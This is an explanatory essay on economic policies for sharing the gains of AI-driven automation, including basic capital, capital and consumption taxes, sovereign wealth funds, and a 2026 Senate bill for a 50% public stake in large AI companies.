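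Universal basic capital gives everyone income-earning assets instead. If the government put a fifth of the capital into a fund that the two owned equally, each would receive $40,000 a year from it, the same as from the basic income. If the economy then grew and capital income doubled, the fund would pay each of them $80,000, while the basic income would stay at $40,000 until politicians raised it. The government could tie a basic income to capital income by law, but Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby against this.

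Recipients of basic capital also have to keep it. If the worker can sell the shares to the owner, the original inequality may soon return, so the survey recommends that nobody be able to sell or accumulate them. However, a family then couldn't sell its shares to pay for an emergency.

No country has permanently adopted a basic income. Experiments have generally found that recipients work only slightly less and feel better and more secure. These results are encouraging for small payments to people who can still find jobs, but none of the experiments could test an income that an entire country lived on.

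The survey also covers a proposal by Larsen and colleagues for countries to cap the total production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. This works much like a tax on capital, but it is harder to evade because owners have to pay before they build anything.

Growiec and colleagues reach these conclusions about full automation, assuming that governments share all tax revenue equally and that AI systems don't take over the economy for themselves:

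| Policy | Ownership of machines | Income gap |
|---|---|---|
| Basic capital | More equal | Narrower |
| Tax on capital or compute | No change | Narrower |
| Permits for robots and compute | No change | Narrower |
| Tax on land or energy | No change | Somewhat narrower |
| Tax on consumption | No change | Somewhat narrower |
| Tax on AI software | No change | No change |

By design, the framework leaves out most of the ways people respond to a tax. Owners might save less or move their machines abroad, and economists who agree on everything in the table still disagree about how much damage that would do.

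### Taxing capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital that takes a larger fraction of larger fortunes. They accept that it would do more economic harm under full automation than it would today, because growth would depend on how much owners reinvest. If machines earn 20% a year and owners reinvest everything, the owners have about 38 times as much capital after 20 years. If a tax takes a quarter of that income and the people who receive the revenue spend it, the owners have about 16 times as much.

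They would accept that drawback because they see almost no other way to stop inequality from growing without limit. They also want to spread ownership, since paying people an income from machines that a few families own would leave those families in control.

Large inheritances would be a good thing to tax first, because taxing them should discourage saving less than taxing the living. People seem to care less about what they leave to heirs than about what they will spend themselves, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned. Trammell and Patel suggest using some of the revenue to top up small inheritances, perhaps with a payment to every newborn.

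Owners who dislike a capital tax can invest in another country, and full automation would make this much easier because robot factories wouldn't need local workers. Some machines might operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

Owners also don't have to move existing machines, because they can build the next ones elsewhere. Suppose an investor has $100 million of equipment in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the equipment earns 5% a year and the investor puts all the income into the low-tax country, that country will have twice as much of the equipment as the high-tax one in about eight years. At a 100% return, this takes less than a year. Fast obsolescence has a similar effect. If equipment loses 30% of its value each year and the investor makes all the replacements in the low-tax country, that country will have twice as much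 after just over a year, even if the total never grows.

Tax havens could also become too powerful to punish. Most are small countries now, and their small populations limit their economies. Under full automation, a haven's economy could grow as fast as its capital. If a haven started with 1% of the world's capital and its capital grew by 50% a year while everyone else's grew by 20%, it would have more capital than the rest of the world combined in about 21 years. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will help governments monitor one another and keep their promises, but call this hope tenuous.

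Governments that can't agree on a tax could instead make it easier for small savers to pool their money, or require fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public sooner. Trammell and Patel also suggest making individuals spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as American foundations must, though the minimum would have to rise with returns.

### Albrecht's warning about wages

Albrecht thinks a capital tax would hurt workers as long as their labour still matters, even if every country adopted it. Owners who can't move their capital abroad can still stop adding to it. They save only if they expect a certain return after tax, so a tax reduces the amount of capital until its pre-tax return rises enough to compensate them. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less.

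The economy from the earlier examples shows how large this effect can be. Its elasticity of substitution is 2, machines lose 15% of their value a year, and savers require a 4% return. Suppose workers earn $50,000 each when saving stops, and the government then takes 25% of owners' income after depreciation. Savers now need a 5.3% return before tax to keep 4%. Capital per worker eventually falls by 27%, and wages fall to about $45,800. The tax raises only about $3,600 per worker, so even if workers received all of it, they would be about $600 a year worse off.

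Owners' income after tax falls by 27%, so the tax does reduce inequality. It also takes time to harm workers. In the first year, before owners let their machines run down, wages are still $50,000 and workers gain about $3,700 each.

Albrecht argues that the easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more capital a tax drives away, so the technology that makes people want the tax also makes it work badly. The argument is persuasive for the decades before full automation, but it relies on the assumption that savers stop investing whenever their return drops below a fixed level. People who want data centres and rockets for their own sake might invest almost as much after a tax, and they would then bear most of the tax themselves.

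The objection is much weaker once labour earns almost nothing, because there are hardly any wages left to reduce. A tax would still slow growth, and a high enough tax could end it. In the same economy, if machines depreciated by only 5% a year, owners would keep accumulating capital under any tax below roughly a third. If machines earned 100% a year after depreciation, a 95% tax would still leave owners with 5%, more than the 4% they need to keep accumulating. The technology that produces extreme inequality might therefore also allow very high taxes without ending growth, provided that owners couldn't move their capital abroad.

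### Land and consumption

Landowners can't move their land or produce less of it in response to a tax, so a land tax doesn't cause capital flight or reduce saving. But the tax can't take more than the land earns. If a field rents for $1,000 a year and the tax on it is $1,200, nobody will want to own the field.

Land and other natural resources earn 5% of income, so taxing away all of those earnings would raise $4,000 a person in a country with an average income of $80,000. Even this much would be hard to collect, because the price of a farm includes its irrigation and buildings, and taxing those would discourage people from building them.

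Trammell and Patel therefore consider a land tax insufficient to limit inequality, but it could do much more to reduce poverty. If the economy grew tenfold and land still earned 5% of national income, the same tax would raise $40,000 a person, though this would matter little to someone who owned a thousandth of the country's robots. If land became as scarce as Barnett expects, its owners would receive a larger share of national income, so the tax would raise more just when workers were struggling to pay for food.

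A consumption tax at a constant rate doesn't discourage saving either, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. But it takes little from people who reinvest most of their income. Suppose the worker with $50,000 spends all of it and the owner with $450,000 spends $100,000. If the government takes a fifth of what they spend and shares the money equally, it collects $30,000 and the worker gains $5,000, compared with $40,000 under the 20% tax on capital income.

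Every dollar that an owner invests may eventually pay for someone's consumption, and a consumption tax would reach it then. But governments would have to keep the tax for as long as the fortune lasts, because owners could otherwise wait to spend until a government lowers it. Trammell and Patel added in January 2026 that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, could be the least harmful tax under full automation, but that ownership would continue to concentrate.

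Growiec and colleagues report that Korinek and Lockwood similarly favour consumption taxes while labour's share of income is falling. These taxes would fail later if AI used much of the economy's output for something other than human consumption, such as building more AI. A government would then have to tax capital directly.

### How much control citizens would get

Once a government has raised the money, it has to decide whether to hand out cash or assets. In June 2026, Trammell and Ho arranged the main proposals by how much control each would give citizens over the machines that produce their income.

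| Scheme | What citizens control |
|---|---|
| Donations by the rich | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for the politicians who set taxes and payments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The same votes, for a government that is also a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares |
| Universal basic capital with switches | Machines that they can direct or turn off |

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. Its advantage over a tax is that, as a shareholder, it receives dividends wherever the company moves. Alaska's fund pays cash to residents, while Norway's mostly helps pay for public services.

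The order isn't strict. Millions of people with a few shares each may have no practical influence over a company, whereas a fund that votes on behalf of all of them could replace the company's managers. But the people then have to trust whoever runs the fund.

A government could also pay cash and let people buy shares if they wanted them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons not to leave that choice to individuals. People used to living on wages might save too little. Widespread ownership protects everyone, including people who would rather spend the money, from domination by a few owners. A large fund can also buy investments that are closed to small savers. The same concerns might lead a government to stop people from borrowing against their future basic income, as American law already does with Social Security.

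### Donations from enormous fortunes

Donating a very small share of billionaires' fortunes could end poverty if those fortunes grew large enough. Suppose American billionaires own $6 trillion and give 1% of it to the world's 8 billion people. Each person gets $7.50. If the fortunes double 16 times, 1% comes to about $490,000 per person.

Sixteen doublings would take about 375 years at 3% growth, 42 years at 30%, and 16 months in Hanson's upload economy. The fortunes would also have to double in how much food and other necessities they could buy. If the price of food rose as fast as the fortunes, the donation would never buy more food than $7.50 does now. And the recipients couldn't make anyone give, since even under a pledge like the one Anthropic's founders have made, the donors choose when to give and to whom.

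The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would turn such donations into a legal duty. AI companies would promise to give away a rising share of their profits if those profits ever reached an enormous size, such as 1% of world output. Companies could expect the promise to cost them little if they made it early, when such profits seem unlikely. But a company that rich might be able to break its contract, and companies that never signed would owe nothing.

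In 2021, Sam Altman proposed that the United States require large companies to pay 2.5% of their market value in shares each year, and landowners to pay 2.5% of the value of their land. Every adult would receive part of the proceeds. If companies paid entirely in new shares and nobody sold them, the public would own half of each company after about 27 years.

### Sanders's bill for a 50% stake

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 to give the public an immediate 50% stake in each of the largest AI companies. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury and receive nothing in return. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million, halving its existing owners' stake.

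*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund's shares would be worth $7 trillion at current prices and that the fund could pay out 5% a year. That payout would be $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans.

The sum is right, but the bill does not guarantee the payment. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, Congress would decide each year how to divide the money between direct payments and other uses such as health care, education and housing. Alaska's payments to its residents, which the bill cites as a model, fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

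The source of the $350 billion in cash is also unclear. The fund would not have to sell shares to make payments, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But private shareholders would own the other half of the companies and receive equal dividends, so the companies would have to pay out a total of $700 billion a year. Sanders acknowledged that many of them don't make a profit. If dividends came to 1% of the shares' value, each person would receive about $206.

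The bill applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from large AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. A company that also has other businesses would have to split off its AI business first. According to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, it would have 90 days, which is very little time to divide a company as large as Google.

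Under the U.S. Senate text, seven commissioners would vote the public's shares and choose as many board members as those shares allowed. They would have to promote workers' welfare, safety, competition and the environment as well as the company's financial health, even when this conflicted with its financial interests. The Treasury would get half of every class of share, so founders couldn't easily keep control through shares with extra votes. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a decision but couldn't pass one alone.

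The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and no more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. These rules would offer some protection against a president who wants to control the AI companies, but one party could write all the lists if it held both chambers.

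The bill had one sponsor, and its last recorded action was its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it (BillTrack50, 2026). Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

### Trump, OpenAI and Amodei

Donald Trump is also interested in public ownership, though on a much smaller scale. In February 2025 he ordered officials to plan a national sovereign wealth fund, but the government had not created one by June 2026, according to The Center Square. That month he said that "pieces" of AI companies "could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner in them. His administration had already taken stakes in other companies, including Intel, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for the plan he described.

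Earlier in the year, OpenAI had proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested setting the stake at 5% of each leading AI company's shares, which the companies would give to the government (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

A 5% stake in OpenAI alone would add little to anyone's income. At the company's June valuation of $850 billion, the stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or $125 per American. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each person about $6. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave a 5% stake and their shares kept their value, the annual payment would be about $103 per person.

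In a TIME interview on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the AI companies but was still undecided about taking shares in them, saying, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a stake in that company.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to wait and see how many jobs AI destroys. In a June policy essay quoted by Roll Call, he wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. He suggested paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains, and mentioned "universal capital accounts" as another possibility.

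A higher capital gains tax would miss much of the wealth that worries Trammell and Patel. Americans owe this tax only when they sell an asset, and heirs generally don't owe it on gains made before the owner's death. A family that reinvested everything and never sold could avoid it for generations. Government-funded capital accounts would reach people who own nothing, but their effect would depend on how much the government put in. Waiting for proof of permanent job losses before acting is risky if workers lose their political power along with their jobs.

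### Objections to public stakes

One objection is that the companies may be worth less than investors think. Fortune (2026) called a stake in firms that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". This is a good argument against buying shares with public money, but a weaker one against Sanders's bill, because the Treasury would pay nothing for its shares and the fund couldn't rescue a failing company. Congress could still rescue one with other money, and might be more tempted to if the public owned half.

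Private companies are also hard to value. The bill would have the Treasury value them at least once a year, using the price of the most recent share sale, an appraisal or another reasonable method. An error would change the annual payment but not the public's stake, which would be half of the shares whatever their price. If the Treasury valued the fund at $7 trillion and the shares were worth $3.5 trillion, a 5% payment would take 10% of their value. The problem would shrink as more AI companies listed their shares, as Anthropic filed to do in October.

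Public ownership could also make the government a worse regulator. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. With a $7 trillion fund, a safety rule that lowered AI share prices by 10% would cost the public $700 billion and cut each American's yearly payment by about $100. Voters might then oppose rules they would otherwise support. Sanders's commissioners would at least have a duty to consider safety, while a president who negotiated a stake directly might care only about its price.

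Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want to offer a small stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Giving up 5% would be a cheap way to avoid losing 50%. In June, Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, warned other technology executives that supporters of nationalising the AI companies had the momentum.

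American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. For example, a startup with $199 million in sales would lose half of its shares if it grew past the $200 million threshold, so its owners might turn away customers. Investors would also anticipate the loss and pay less for shares in any promising new company.

Other critics quoted by The Center Square expect AI companies to move abroad. The bill would still tax a company that left but kept its American managers or most of its old shareholders. Stopping investors from founding the next company abroad would be harder. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) argues that AI companies are very different from the industries that pay for funds like Norway's and Alaska's. AI developers can choose where to work, unlike oil companies, which have to operate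 where the oil is.

Norway spreads its oil money across thousands of companies around the world, while Sanders's fund would begin with only AI shares. Holding only AI shares would be reckless for an ordinary pension fund, but it makes sense as insurance against losing jobs to AI. If AI replaces most workers, the shares will probably be very valuable when people need the money. If the AI boom fails, the payments will be small, but most people will still have jobs. The insurance would fail if AI destroyed jobs while competition kept AI companies' profits low.

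None of these American plans would pay foreigners. According to a finding in the U.S. Senate text, AI comes from humanity's collective knowledge and its wealth "must benefit humanity", but the payments would go only to people in the United States, about 4% of the world's population. Divided among everyone on Earth, the same $350 billion would be about $43 each.

Other governments could buy shares in AI companies once they were listed. Norway's fund could easily afford to, but poor countries have much less to invest. They could tax AI services sold within their borders, even if the company and its data centres are elsewhere, though a developer could respond by leaving a small market. Growiec and colleagues mention Garman's proposal for a fund that owns part of each large company, with each company contributing according to its sales in the country. A poor country that tried this would collect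 little, because its people buy little AI.
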